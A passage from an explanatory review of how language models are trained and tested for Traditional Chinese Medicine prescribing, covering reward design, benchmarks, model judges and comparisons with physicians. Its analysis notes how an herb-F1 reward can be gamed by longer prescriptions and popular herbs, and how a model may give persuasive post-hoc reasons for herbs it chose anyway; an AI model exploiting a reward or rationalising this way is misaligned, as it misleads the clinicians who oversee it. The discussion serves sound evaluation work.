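|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 26.8 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.8 | 34.5 |
| 14 billion | 29.8 | 30.9 | 37.0 |

The first two stages, with all their data, added 1.1 points to the largest model, and reinforcement learning on about 24,000 cases added 6.1. The earlier stages may still have helped, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. Hua and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning directly to the original Qwen3, which would have shown how much the earlier training contributed.

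The final score was 37.0, compared with 32.7 for Qwen3-235B, the best of the outside models, and 32.3 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Even the smallest Lingdan-V2 model beat both. On LingLan's hard cases, reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 17.4 to 24.9.

Most of Lingdan-V2's lead over DeepSeek-R1 comes from naming more herbs. Their precision was almost the same, at 36.6% and 35.7%, but Lingdan-V2's recall was 38.9% and DeepSeek-R1's was 30.6%. For a reference prescription of ten herbs, this corresponds roughly to Lingdan-V2 writing 10.6 herbs and matching 3.9, while DeepSeek-R1 writes 8.6 and matches 3.1. Recall also accounted for nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on the team's private digestive cases.

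A reward based on herb F1 would be expected to produce longer prescriptions. These could still be an improvement, since DeepSeek-R1 seems to write shorter prescriptions than the physicians do. But a model can learn the usual length of a prescription and a few popular herbs without getting better at diagnosing the patient.

The reward doesn't depend on the syndrome, so a model could match the herbs while explaining them badly. The syndrome scores give some reason to suspect this of Lingdan-V2. It scored 12.1 for naming the syndrome, hardly more than DeepSeek-V3.1's 11.9. Both scores are low partly because the matching is strict and syndromes have many names. When the scoring allowed for synonyms, Lingdan-V2 scored 24.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 22.9, still a much smaller lead than Lingdan-V2 had on herbs.

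Doses didn't improve much either. For matching herbs, Lingdan-V2's doses were off by 4.3 g on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 4.1 g. A developer could add dose accuracy to the reward, but would then have to decide how many grams of error are as bad as a missing herb.

### Cases from 1, 5, 10 and 20 physicians

Training on cases from more physicians made learning harder, although more varied data usually helps a model. Hua and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on cases from 1, 5, 10 and 20 physicians over the first 3,000 training steps. The reward rose most with one physician and less with each larger group. The team tried four other settings with the 10-physician cases on the smallest model, and none produced a lasting improvement.

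Their explanation is that physicians often treat similar patients differently, while the reward accepts only one prescription per case. As an invented example, suppose every physician would give a certain patient the same four core herbs and add six of their own, with no overlap among these additions. Nothing in the case identifies which physician wrote the reference, and this limits what the model can learn.

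With one physician, the model can learn all ten herbs and score 1.0. With two, copying either one scores 1.0 half the time and 0.4 otherwise, an average of 0.70. The model does better by prescribing all 16 herbs, which scores 20/26, or 0.77, every time, although neither physician would write that prescription. With five, the best strategy is to prescribe only the four core herbs, which scores 8/14, or 0.57, but omits every herb that adapts the formula to the patient.

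So the highest possible reward falls as more physicians join, and a prescription that no physician would choose can earn it. The reward also becomes noisier, because the same prescription may earn 1.0 for one patient and 0.4 for a nearly identical one.

Studies support the premise that physicians disagree. *Unlocking the Mystery of the Therapeutic Effects of Chinese Medicine on Cancer* describes doctors recommending different and even opposite treatments for the same patient. In *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription*, TCM raters agreed only slightly on the syndrome and on the acupuncture points. Most were no better than chance at identifying the correct syndrome, which suggests that some of the disagreement is error. Hua and colleagues treat the different prescriptions as clinically reasonable alternatives, but their data cannot be used to tell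 good alternatives from mistakes.

The experiment is also fairly weak evidence. The curves show the reward during training, and a model that matches one physician closely may be worse for other physicians' patients. The groups may also have differed in their diseases or the quality of their notes, and the single physician may have had unusually consistent habits. A better test would train a model on each group and compare the models on patients whose physicians were in none of the groups.

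Hua and colleagues trained the final model on cases from six physicians. From about 20,000 cases by more than 40 physicians, they selected five physicians for quality and expanded those five's cases into 9,849 training examples. A digestive specialist supplied another 14,363. Training used 25,000 prompts from the five physicians' cases and 15,000 from the specialist's, so one person's prescriptions were the target for more than a third of the prompts.

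This makes the reward more consistent but discards the experience of most of the physicians. If none of the six uses a certain herb, the model gets no reward for prescribing it, however well it suits the patient. Users also can't tell whose habits the model has learned. The model also improved on LingLan, which suggests that it learned more than six people's habits, unless the benchmark includes cases from the same physicians.

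There are other ways to handle disagreement. Besides labelling each case with its physician or school, a developer could have several physicians prescribe for each patient and let the reward count only the closest match:

r_pres = max_k F1(y, ref_k)

where y is the model's prescription and ref_k is the one by physician k. In the example with two physicians, copying either one would then score 1.0, and the 16-herb mixture would still score 0.77. The cost is that every training case needs several prescriptions.

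Experts could also score the model's prescriptions directly. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, five senior TCM physicians rated anonymous reports on nine aspects of diagnosis and treatment, a method that allows more than one good answer. But Lingdan-V2's training produced at least 320,000 answers (eight for each of 40,000 prompts), far too many for a panel to read. A developer could instead train a reward model on a sample of expert ratings, but the result would then depend on how well the reward model imitates the experts.

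### Training on the steps from syndrome to formula

Lingdan-V2's reward ignores what the model writes before the prescription, apart from its format and length. Chen and colleagues trained the reasoning itself. Their model writes a chain of reasoning z for the case x and then a prescription y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | z, x)

The chain has four parts: the syndrome, the treatment principle, the role of each important herb, and a check for forbidden combinations. A physician can then see where the model went wrong. If the patient has heat signs but the model diagnosed a cold syndrome and chose warming herbs, the error is in the first part.

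Chen and colleagues trained their model in four stages. They fine-tuned it on symptoms and prescriptions, added reasoning chains, then follow-up visits that included the earlier prescription, and finally used DPO to discourage forbidden herb pairs. They tested 12 models on 871 cases. Their main score ranges from 0 to 1, with 35% of the weight on doses, 30% on herb F1, and the rest on safety, the number of herbs, and a second measure of overlap.

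Mistral-7B scored 0.113 before training and 0.701 after the first stage, which was plain fine-tuning. GPT-5, which was not trained on these records, scored 0.664. Chen and colleagues attribute the small model's higher score mainly to the first stage, and say the later stages bring smaller improvements in reasoning, follow-up and safety.

The comparison also favors Mistral, which was trained on 40,000 prescriptions from the same outpatient departments that supplied the test and so had learned their usual herbs and doses. GPT-5 had no examples from those departments, and the test would have been fairer if its prompt had included a few.

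The large gain from fine-tuning seems to contradict the results of Lingdan-V2, whose 14-billion-parameter model gained little before reinforcement learning. The starting models may explain much of the difference. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B could hardly write a usable TCM prescription, while Qwen3 already could. Qwen3.5-9B, which Chen and colleagues also trained, fell from 0.514 to 0.449 with plain fine-tuning, though they think its long-winded output caused scoring errors. They also fine-tuned only on prescriptions, which were a small part of Lingdan-V2's fine-tuning data.

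The value of the reasoning chains is harder to judge. In the pilot experiment where checked chains halved the rate of self-contradiction, practitioners could also verify 62% of the reasoning steps, compared with 33% after training on free-form reasoning, and the prescription score was 0.651 compared with 0.423. Because both versions wrote out their reasoning, the pilot shows that checked reasoning in a fixed order works better than free-form reasoning, but it doesn't show whether either works better than no reasoning.

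In the main experiment, adding the chains seemed to make prescriptions much worse. Mistral-7B's herb F1 fell from 0.519 to 0.276. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the scoring program, which often failed to find the prescription in the long answers. When they extracted only herbs followed by a dose, herb F1 rose to 0.758, but the overall prescription score was 0.528, compared with 0.701 after plain fine-tuning. Because the corrected figures conflict, it remains unclear whether the chains improve the prescription.

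Another score in the study, which combines prescription quality with reasoning, rose from 0.728 to 0.766 between the second and last stages. This rise cannot show that prescriptions improved, because Chen and colleagues used the first stage's prescription score throughout, so only the reasoning part could change. There is better evidence from two practitioners who reviewed 100 cases from a larger Mistral model and found that quality improved from stage to stage, but it covers only that model.

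One example from the study suggests that training on chains mainly adds reasoning that a physician can check. A patient had a distended abdomen, loose stools, fatigue, a pale tongue and a weak pulse. After plain fine-tuning, the model prescribed seven herbs, including codonopsis 15 g and poria 15 g. After training on chains, it prescribed the same seven herbs at the same doses, but it also diagnosed spleen-*qi* deficiency with dampness and explained which herbs treat which part of the problem.

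Such an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't change the prescription. It can also mislead, because a model can learn to give convincing reasons for herbs it would have chosen anyway. All 871 test cases were first visits, so follow-up visits remain untested.

### Training a model to use retrieved text

A model that writes out its reasoning may still lack the facts it needs, and giving it the right documents doesn't ensure that it will use them well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems in *Evaluating and Improving Syndrome Differentiation Thinking Ability in Large Language Models* by combining retrieval with fine-tuning. They compare this to an open-book exam, in which students do well only if they have practised finding and interpreting the answers.

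The team wrote 800 training examples, each with a question, relevant passages from a TCM knowledge base, and the right answer. They used these to fine-tune InternLM2, a Chinese model with 20 billion parameters. The test had 200 cases from a published casebook. In one task, the model chose the mechanism of the illness from ten options, and in another it chose the syndrome.

The tuned model got 85.7% on mechanisms and 81.2% on syndromes, while Qwen-Max, the best general model, got 57.1% and 63.6%. Retrieval alone raised Qwen-Max's scores by 15.3 and 14.2 points, so much of this difference came from the documents. If those gains start from the scores above, Qwen-Max with retrieval reached about 72% and 78%. The tuned model's lead on syndromes would then be about three points, or six cases, which could easily be chance. Its lead on mechanisms would be about 13 points, though the two systems started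 from different models.

Asking models to reason step by step helped less reliably, and lowered ChatGPT-4's score on syndromes from 39.4% to 36.3%. In one case of paralysis, which the casebook attributed to kidney and blood deficiency, step-by-step reasoning led to a false finding of internal heat, and retrieval alone led to a false finding of blood stasis. The tuned model avoided both errors.

These results may overstate how well the method would work on new patients. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not say where the 800 training cases came from, or whether the knowledge base included the casebook used for the test. If it did, the system could have retrieved the answers. Choosing from ten options is also easier than naming a syndrome unaided, and none of the tasks required the system to name herbs.

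*ZhiFangDanTai* (2025) combines fine-tuning with retrieval from a knowledge graph for herbal formulas. The advantage for a hospital is that fine-tuning can teach the model how to use references that stay outside it, where the hospital can update them.

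## Testing models on Chinese medicine

Developers can combine retrieval, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in many ways, and they need tests to find out which combination works. Nearly all published tests compare the model's answer with one that people have already approved. The tests differ in how much the model has to do by itself and in who decides which answers are correct.

| Kind of test | What the model does | What decides the score | What the score misses |
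|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | Picks an option | The exam key | Questioning a patient, writing a prescription |
| Clinical scenario | Does one step of hospital work | A key or a list of criteria | Whether the steps fit together for one patient |
| Case record | Names the syndrome and prescribes | What one physician wrote | Other valid treatments |
| Expert rating | Answers freely | Physicians' opinions | Errors that the physicians share |
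| Model judge | Answers freely | Another model's opinion | Errors and preferences of the judge |
| Patient outcome | Advises on real patients | Patients' health, compared with a control group | Which part of the advice helped |

### Licensing exams

Exam questions take the least work to use, because the examiners have already written the answer key. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TCM-Eval*, collected 5,499 questions from ten papers of the national exam for TCM practitioners and had practitioners write 600 new ones. One example question is which examination physicians most commonly use to confirm epidemic meningitis, a bacterial infection of the membranes around the brain. The options are a stained smear of fluid from the spots on the skin, an antibody test, and cultures of spinal fluid, blood or bone marrow.

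One exam question asks which test is "most commonly used" to "confirm" an infection, and the expected answer is the smear. DeepSeek-R1 chose the spinal fluid culture, explaining that a smear is faster but can miss the infection. Cheng and colleagues blame a lack of TCM knowledge, but the exam also covers biomedicine, law and ethics, and this question contains no TCM. A physician could defend either answer, depending on whether they give more weight to "most commonly used" or "confirm", so a hospital can learn very little about the model from this lost mark.

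Old exam papers also circulate online with their answers, so a model may have learned them in pretraining, a problem called contamination. A model that relies on memorized answers should do worse on new questions. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 92.1% to 97.8% on the ten papers but 79.7% on the 600 new questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.6% on the new questions, higher than on eight of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's performance also stayed about the same.

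If the new questions were simply harder, all three models should have dropped. The uneven pattern therefore suggests that Kimi-K2 had seen many of the old ones. A rough estimate assumes that it always gets a memorised question right and otherwise does as well as on new questions. If s is the share it has memorised, then

old score = s + (1 − s) × new score

An average of 94.8% on the old papers gives an s of about 74%. This is probably too high, because the new questions may happen to cover topics where Kimi-K2 is weak.

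A drop in score on new questions suggests that a model memorized old ones, but a steady score is weaker evidence that it did not. Cheng and colleagues' own model, ZhiMingTang-M1, scored 95.7% on the new questions after training on textbooks and 1,601 mock exams. Its training data may not have included those questions, but it covered the same syllabus in the same format. As another precaution, Hua and colleagues have published LingLan's questions but, for now, not the reference answers. This slows leaks but also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in the answers.

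### Clinical scenarios

MedBench, an early Chinese benchmark, combined exam questions with artificial patient records. Ouyang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) objected that this tests exam skills, and built *CliMedBench*, a set of 33,735 questions drawn mainly from the records of leading Chinese hospitals. The questions cover 14 scenarios, including choosing tests, making a diagnosis, planning treatment and writing discharge instructions.

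In one item from a small extra set with images, the model must diagnose a patient's shoulder problem from an ultrasound scan marked with an arrow. The reference answer is bursitis, because the scan shows fluid and a thickened lining in the cushion under the top of the shoulder. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model at the time, identified abnormal echoes but gave a torn or inflamed tendon, calcification or some other change as possible causes. Such an item tests only one step of diagnosis, since a physician would also know how the shoulder moves and when the pain began.

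CliMedBench and MedBench ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.943. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that CliMedBench is valid, but it could equally mean that the hospital records added little to an exam-based test. The comparison probably covered few models, since a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.943 if two adjacent models swap places.

Adding a false reference to knowledge questions reduced the average accuracy of 11 models from 47.3% to 8.3%, and GPT-4's from 70.8% to 25.0%. This weakness matters because patients often bring wrong information to a consultation, and an ordinary exam would not reveal it.

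A poor scoring method can also hide large differences between models. For a task on detecting wrong treatments, Ouyang and colleagues scored each answer by how similar in meaning it was to the reference. GPT-4 scored 81.3 and ChatMed, a small medical model, scored 75.8. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4 scored 70.8% and ChatMed scored 9.3%. ChatMed seems to have got its high similarity score mostly by writing about the right topic.

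MLB, by He and colleagues, covers a wider range of work, with 22 data sets and 64 clinical specialties. About 300 physicians from top-grade hospitals reviewed the items. Kimi-K2 scored 87.8% on medical records and 61.3% on services for patients, but some of this gap may come from differences in the scoring rules. In most of the record tasks, a model gets partial credit for each piece of information it extracts. In the service tasks, it must pick the right option three times in a row, with the options reordered each time.

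A model that answers correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, passes all three rounds in 61% of cases (0.85³). Real errors tend to repeat, so Kimi-K2's accuracy on a single attempt was probably between 61% and 85%. Kimi-K2 scored 73.2% on the medical knowledge questions, which used the same three-round rule, so the service questions were harder for it by about 12 points rather than 26.

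### Case records and the names of syndromes

In a case-record test, the model must reach the decisions a physician recorded. *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents TCM-BEST4SDT, built from 300 cases and 300 multiple-choice questions on TCM knowledge, ethics and content safety. In one case, a child has acute convulsions, a high temperature and a rapid pulse after playing and sweating in warm weather.

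The model selects the syndrome and the treatment principle from ten options each. It then writes the cause, the mechanism, the herbs with their doses, and instructions for preparing and adjusting the formula. One syndrome that fits these signs is "liver heat stirring wind", an example from the annotator guidelines. TCM attributes convulsions and tremors to "wind". The treatment principle is to clear heat, cool the liver and extinguish wind, and a matching prescription includes forsythia for the heat and centipede for the wind.

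GPT-5.2 had the best score on the cases (0.842 out of 1) but only 0.657 on TCM knowledge, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.957. Exam knowledge predicted the case scores poorly, at least for these two models. With the cases weighted at 40% of the total score and the knowledge questions at 30%, GPT-5.2 ranks below the much smaller Qwen3-32B overall, though it would rank higher for anyone who cares mainly about cases.

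LingLan shows the effect of the question format more directly. Its 25,620 items include 2,000 case records, for which the model must name the syndrome, treatment principle, herbs and doses unaided. The same cases also appear as 6,000 multiple-choice questions. In Hua and colleagues' tests for Lingdan-V2, the results on syndromes varied greatly with the format.

| Model | Licensing exam | Names the syndrome, strict scoring | Names the syndrome, tolerant scoring | Picks the syndrome from five options |
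|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.5 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 86.9 |
| Lingdan-V2, 14 billion parameters | 91.7 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 90.8 |

GPT-5 scored about half as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 at naming syndromes but slightly better at choosing them from five options. Much of its low naming score probably comes from using different names for the same syndromes. The multiple-choice format is too easy, though, because the 2,000 cases contain 1,562 different syndromes and the model considers only five at a time. Hua and colleagues took the wrong options from similar cases but favoured the less similar ones among them. A model's real ability lies at some unknown point between its two scores.

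Under strict scoring, a name counts as correct if it contains the reference name or the reference name contains it. Tolerant scoring also accepts a name if its character overlap with the reference name is at least 0.7, calculated with the formula for herb F1. Character overlap is a crude way to find synonyms. The terms 胃阴不足 and 胃阴亏虚 both mean stomach-*yin* deficiency, but they share only two of their four characters. Their overlap is (2 × 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.50, so the rule rejects the pair. But it accepts 胃阳不足, stomach-*yang* deficiency, as a match for 胃阴不足, because they share three characters and their overlap is 0.75. Since *yin* cools the body and *yang* warms it, patients with these two deficiencies would need nearly opposite herbs.

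The rise from about 12 to about 23 is only a rough estimate of the error caused by synonyms, because the tolerant score still misses some synonyms and may count some real mistakes as correct. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no list of synonyms broad enough to solve this. Naming is much less of a problem for prescriptions, where DeepSeek-V3.1's herb F1 rose only from 32.1 to 32.2 under tolerant scoring.

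Other scoring choices also affect the results. On multiple-answer questions about basic TCM knowledge, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 62.4% when only the exact set of options counted as correct, and 90.6 with partial credit. TCMChat, a small TCM model, had an average dose error of 0.0 g because it matched almost no herbs, and the scoring program records an error of zero when nothing matches. DeepSeek-R1's overall score is 51.1 in the LingLan paper and 64.6 in the Lingdan-V2 paper, even though its results on the individual tasks are the same, because the two papers average different sets of measures.

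LingLan's hard subset puts the 14 models used to select it at a disadvantage against any other model. For each task, Hua and colleagues chose the 400 items with the highest difficulty scores, which depend mainly on how badly those 14 models did on them. On single-choice questions about patent medicines, Qwen3-14B, one of the 14, fell from 58.9% on the full benchmark to 9.8% on the hard subset, while Baichuan2-13B, an older and weaker model outside the group, fell only from 41.6% to 24.8%. Lingdan-V2 was also outside the group. Its overall lead over DeepSeek-R1 grows from 2.5 points on the full benchmark to 6.4 on the hard subset, probably in part because of the selection.

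### Why a valid prescription can score low

For a patient who has spleen-*qi* deficiency with dampness, one physician might prescribe Xiangsha Liujunzi decoction, which has eight herbs including codonopsis, and another might prescribe Shenling Baizhu powder, which has ten including ginseng. Both formulas are standard for this kind of complaint. They share four herbs (atractylodes, poria, liquorice and amomum), so if one is the reference, the other has a herb F1 of (2 × 4)/(8 + 10) = 0.44. If the eight-herb formula is the reference, a model that copied it but replaced codonopsis with a poisonous herb would score 0.88.

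LingLan's best average, 37 out of 100, is hard to interpret. The model may often prescribe badly, or it may often prescribe sensible treatments that the recorded physician did not choose. A second physician's score on the same cases would help distinguish these possibilities, but Hua and colleagues report scores only for models.

Results on the study's own digestive cases suggest that physicians' prescribing habits matter a great deal to scores. Lingdan-V2 scored 52.8 on these cases, almost 16 points more than on LingLan. The untuned Qwen3-14B scored 33.3 on them and 29.8 on LingLan, so they were only slightly easier. Lingdan-V2 had trained on a digestive specialist's prescriptions, and most of its extra gain probably came from learning how such physicians prescribe.

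Counting the closest match among several physicians' prescriptions, as a reward could in training, would by itself raise every score, because more references give more chances of a match. A fair comparison leaves out one physician j at a time and scores both that physician's prescription and the model's prescription y against the rest:

physician's score = average over j of max_{k≠j} F1(ref_j, ref_k)

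model's score = average over j of max_{k≠j} F1(y, ref_k)

If physicians averaged 0.50 and the model 0.45, the model would be almost as close to the physicians as they are to each other. A score of 0.45 would look much worse if the physicians averaged 0.80. Collecting five prescriptions for each of LingLan's 2,000 cases would be a lot of work, but a random sample of 200 cases would probably be enough to estimate the physicians' score.

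An expert panel, such as the one in the 60-case study *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, can approve a prescription that none of its members would have written. But a panel is slow, and a well-written explanation may persuade it to accept a mediocre formula. Panel members should not know which answers come from a model, and at least two of them should rate each answer so that the researchers can measure how often the raters disagree.

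### Agreement between raters, and models as judges

Raters can agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each rater chose at random but gave each rating as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

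Two physicians annotated 50 trial cases for TCM-BEST4SDT and reached a kappa of 0.83. This is very high for TCM, where raters in an earlier study agreed only slightly on the syndrome. The two annotators had trained together on shared rules and worked from written cases that already described the tongue and pulse. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but two physicians who examined the same patient separately could still disagree.

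Physicians cannot read every answer from every model, so many benchmarks use another model as the judge. He and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer to MLB's open questions twice, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a physician reviewed any answer whose two scores differed by more than 0.25. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 19,000 expert-annotated scoring points from disputed answers.

On disputed answers that it had not trained on, the tuned judge agreed with the experts 92.1% of the time, up from 71.0% before tuning. GPT-5 agreed 66.3% of the time, because it rejected nearly half of the points that the experts accepted. The published figures imply that the experts accepted about 68% of all points, so a judge that accepted every point would have agreed with them more often than GPT-5 did. For the tuned judge, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.58, which gives a kappa of (0.92 −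 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.81.

This is good evidence that training on physicians' decisions makes a better judge than choosing a more powerful model. But the evidence covers only answers on which two runs of GPT-4o disagreed. Both runs can easily make the same mistake, and then no physician looks at the answer.

Qwen3-32B, the judge in TCM-BEST4SDT, is also one of the 15 models tested. It ranked fourth on the cases with 0.824, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 0.788. On LingLan, which is scored by a program, Qwen3-32B did worse than DeepSeek-R1 at naming syndromes and at prescribing. A judge's preference for its own style could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the tests. Any such preference was not strong enough to put Qwen3-32B ahead of GPT-5.2, which came first.

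Li, Guo and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of three senior physicians on 50 cases and found a correlation of 0.81. All 50 answers came from Gemini 3 Pro, so the check could not show whether the judge overrates Qwen's answers. The correlation would also be the same if the judge scored every answer 0.1 too high. A better check would have physicians and the judge score answers from both Qwen and other models. If the judge overrates its own model family, the gap between its scores and the physicians' will be larger for Qwen's answers than for the others.

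TCM-BEST4SDT evaluates prescriptions with a reward model that scores how well a formula fits the syndrome, rather than comparing it with a single reference answer. Xiangsha Liujunzi decoction and Shenling Baizhu powder could therefore both get full marks for the same case. To build the reward model, the team had fifteen early-career physicians rate prescriptions from hospital cases, then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the resulting examples. On another 2,982 examples, the model distinguished matching from non-matching prescriptions with 98.5% accuracy.

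Accuracy was 100% in internal medicine, surgery and paediatrics, which suggests that the non-matching prescriptions were easy to recognise. Telling a warming formula from a cooling one is much easier than spotting one wrong herb in an otherwise good formula. The reward model also generates the reference answers on herb safety and on how the formula works. Experts judged 90% of a sample of these answers correct, so a model may sometimes lose points for a correct answer because the reference is wrong.

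### Agreement with practitioners and benefit to patients

None of these scores depends on whether a patient got better. TCM-BEST4SDT comes closest, because Li, Guo and colleagues kept only cases with reported improvement and no reported harm. But many complaints improve on their own, so useless prescriptions can pass this filter. Suppose that 100 patients take a useless formula and 60 improve, while another 100 take an effective one and 80 improve. Keeping only the patients who improved lowers the useless formula's share of cases from 50% to 43% (60 of 140). A model that matched the remaining prescriptions perfectly would still recommend the useless formula in 43% of those cases.

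It is still reasonable to judge models by practitioners' standards. A patient who chooses a TCM clinic expects competent TCM, and a model that confuses two herbs, or identifies a heat syndrome and prescribes warming herbs, has made a mistake by TCM's standards. Physicians can also supervise a model more easily if it reasons as they do, and a familiar formula is probably safer than one the model invented. Testing a model's agreement with practitioners takes days, while a trial takes months or years and may end after the developer has replaced the model. Biomedical models are also tested on exams and guidelines, so it would be unfair to require trials only for TCM models.

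Biomedical guidelines can be wrong, but many of their recommendations rest on trials, so a model's agreement with them is indirect evidence that its advice would help patients. Agreement with a TCM physician is such evidence only where trials have shown that the treatment works. Physicians can agree for centuries on a treatment that does not help, as European physicians did on bloodletting, and a model scored on its agreement with physicians will score higher if it repeats their error.

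Scoring models by practitioners' standards can penalise the best advice. A child with convulsions and a high temperature may have meningitis and needs emergency care. None of TCM-BEST4SDT's 14 criteria for such cases covers sending a patient to hospital, so a model that advised the parents to call an ambulance, and prescribed no herbs, would score very badly.

Practitioners' standards are the right test of whether a model practises TCM competently, and a model that fails them should not be used in a TCM clinic. But they do not measure whether patients benefit, so a high score should not count as evidence of benefit. That requires trials that separately test whether the herbs work and whether the model's advice is as good as a physician's.

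If a trial compared only the model and TCM physicians, equal results could mean that both helped patients or that neither did. A third group, given a placebo that looks and tastes like the herbs, would show which was true. A fourth group could receive a safe formula for the wrong syndrome, to test whether syndrome differentiation matters.

Trials of this kind are feasible for common, mild complaints. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of patients who improve, researchers would need about 350 patients in each group. A trial with four groups would therefore need about 1,400 patients. Several large TCM hospitals could probably recruit that many people with, for example, recurrent stomach pain within a year. The researchers would have to use the same version of the model throughout, and a later version would need at least a smaller test of its own.

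## Specialised models compared with general models and physicians

Until someone runs such trials, hospitals have to choose a TCM model using comparisons on written cases. In 2023, general models were much weaker in Chinese medicine than they are now, so training a specialised model was the obvious choice. By 2025, the best general models outscored most specialised ones and, in several comparisons, practising physicians too. Local adaptation can still be worthwhile, mainly when a developer starts from a strong recent model and targets one well-defined task.

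### Sixty outpatient cases

The fullest direct comparison is *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*. The researchers collected 349 outpatient cases from 62 hospitals and chose 60, covering kidney, thyroid, heart, digestive and other complaints. Each file contained the history, the tongue and pulse findings, and any test results. Twelve general models and four specialised ones, all available by September 2025, wrote a report on every case. Sixty TCM physicians, with an average of 13.5 years of practice, each wrote reports on six cases, so every case had six physician reports.

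Without knowing who had written the reports, five senior TCM physicians scored them from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions: the TCM diagnosis, syndrome, Western diagnosis, treatment principle, prescription, ingredients, amounts, instructions for taking the medicine, and medical advice.

On average, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.667 points higher than the physicians, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.629 higher and GPT-5 scored 0.627 higher. The differences between the three models are too small to rank them. DeepSeek-R1 beat the physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases, Claude Opus 4 in 57 and GPT-5 in 55. Each model outscored an average of 5.5 to 5.7 of the six physicians per case, so a few weak physicians cannot explain these results.

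Three of the four specialised models (HuatuoGPT-II, BianCang and Huatuo) scored far below the physicians and beat them in almost no cases, partly because they often gave different patients the same template diagnosis. BianCang did poorly despite its strong textbook knowledge. In tests by Hua and colleagues, its versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 88.9% and 91.2% on licensing questions, both higher than GPT-5.

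The fourth specialised model was the research team's own BenCao, which consists of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents. It ranked below the leaders but had a better average rank than GPT-4o, the model it runs on. That advantage is uncertain, since GPT-4o beat the physicians' average in 50 cases and BenCao in 46. The instructions Xie and colleagues published for BenCao forbid it to prescribe, so the team presumably tested it with different ones. On these results, a clinic using GPT-4o would have gained more by switching to GPT-5 than by adding BenCao's instructions.

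The specialised models scored low in this comparison, but the results are stronger evidence against the old, small models tested than against specialisation itself. Huatuo and HuatuoGPT-II date from 2023, and HuatuoGPT-II's developers trained it on medical documents in general, with no particular focus on TCM. The researchers considered 11 TCM models but tested only four, partly because some developers had not released theirs.

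### Longer prescriptions and different herbs

The leading general models scored well, but their prescriptions differed from those of physicians. Most of them used more herbs and a higher total dose than physicians did, especially GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The share of prescriptions containing liquorice was 26 percentage points higher for the models than for physicians, and the difference was 22 points for codonopsis and 18 for poria. These common, mild herbs fit many formulas, so adding them requires little judgement about the patient. Physicians were slightly more likely to choose aconite and dried ginger, which are strong warming herbs that suit fewer patients.

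When both the models and the physicians prescribed bupleurum, the models gave 7.56 g more on average, across 37 cases. If the physicians had used 9 g, as in the gastritis trial's formula for liver-*qi* stagnation, the models' average would have been nearly 17 g. The next largest excess, for eucommia bark, was only 1.37 g, so a few very large doses may have produced much of the bupleurum difference. For several other herbs, including Chinese yam, coix seed and salvia root, the models gave about 3 g less than the physicians. The models' higher total dose therefore probably came mostly from prescribing more herbs.

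Some of the models' prescriptions contained expensive ingredients, such as ginseng and dendrobium, or ingredients from protected or endangered animals, such as pangolin scales and antelope horn. Physicians tended to write short, affordable prescriptions. None of the nine scores covered price or availability, so a prescription could score well even if the patient could not afford it or the pharmacy could not supply it.

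Physicians also often wrote an initial treatment, a follow-up date and the changes they would make depending on how the patient responded, while the models tended to give a single definitive answer. Rating a single written report gives little credit for plans to learn more at later visits.

### Why the physicians may have scored low

Many of the physicians had specialties that did not fit the cases well. Eleven were paediatricians, ten specialised in *tuina*, a therapeutic massage, and eight in acupuncture. These 29 physicians, nearly half the group, probably write fewer herbal prescriptions for adults than a typical TCM internist. The researchers let physicians choose cases close to their specialty, but the paediatricians could not do so because the youngest patient was 26.

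The physicians were also volunteers writing about patients they would never meet. In a clinic, they could have asked more questions or felt the pulse themselves. Working only from the file did not put the models at a disadvantage, because they perform best when the case is complete and in writing.

The models had their largest leads on medical advice and medication instructions, where several were more than a point ahead. If DeepSeek-R1 was one of them, these two dimensions accounted for at least a third of its overall lead, and its lead on the other seven averaged at most 0.57 points. A model can add paragraphs on diet, sleep and warning signs in seconds, while a physician may write one line and tell the patient the rest.

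Raters may also have recognised the models by their style, which could have raised or lowered the scores. ChatGPT explained its diagnoses in brackets, Gemini often added that its advice was for reference only, and DeepSeek mixed English terms into its Chinese. Length alone does not explain the ranking, because GPT-5 wrote by far the longest reports but scored about the same as the relatively concise Claude Opus 4.

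The raters agreed fairly well when the researchers averaged all five scores. The reliability of the average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for the models' prescriptions and 0.67 for the physicians'. The reliability R₁ of a single rater follows from the reliability R_k of an average of k raters:

R₁ = R_k / (k − (k − 1) R_k)

With five raters, this gives about 0.65 for the models' prescriptions and 0.29 for the physicians'. Some of the difference arises because three of the models were very poor, which any rater could spot. But 0.29 is low in itself, and it means that senior TCM physicians often disagreed about which of their colleagues' prescriptions were good.

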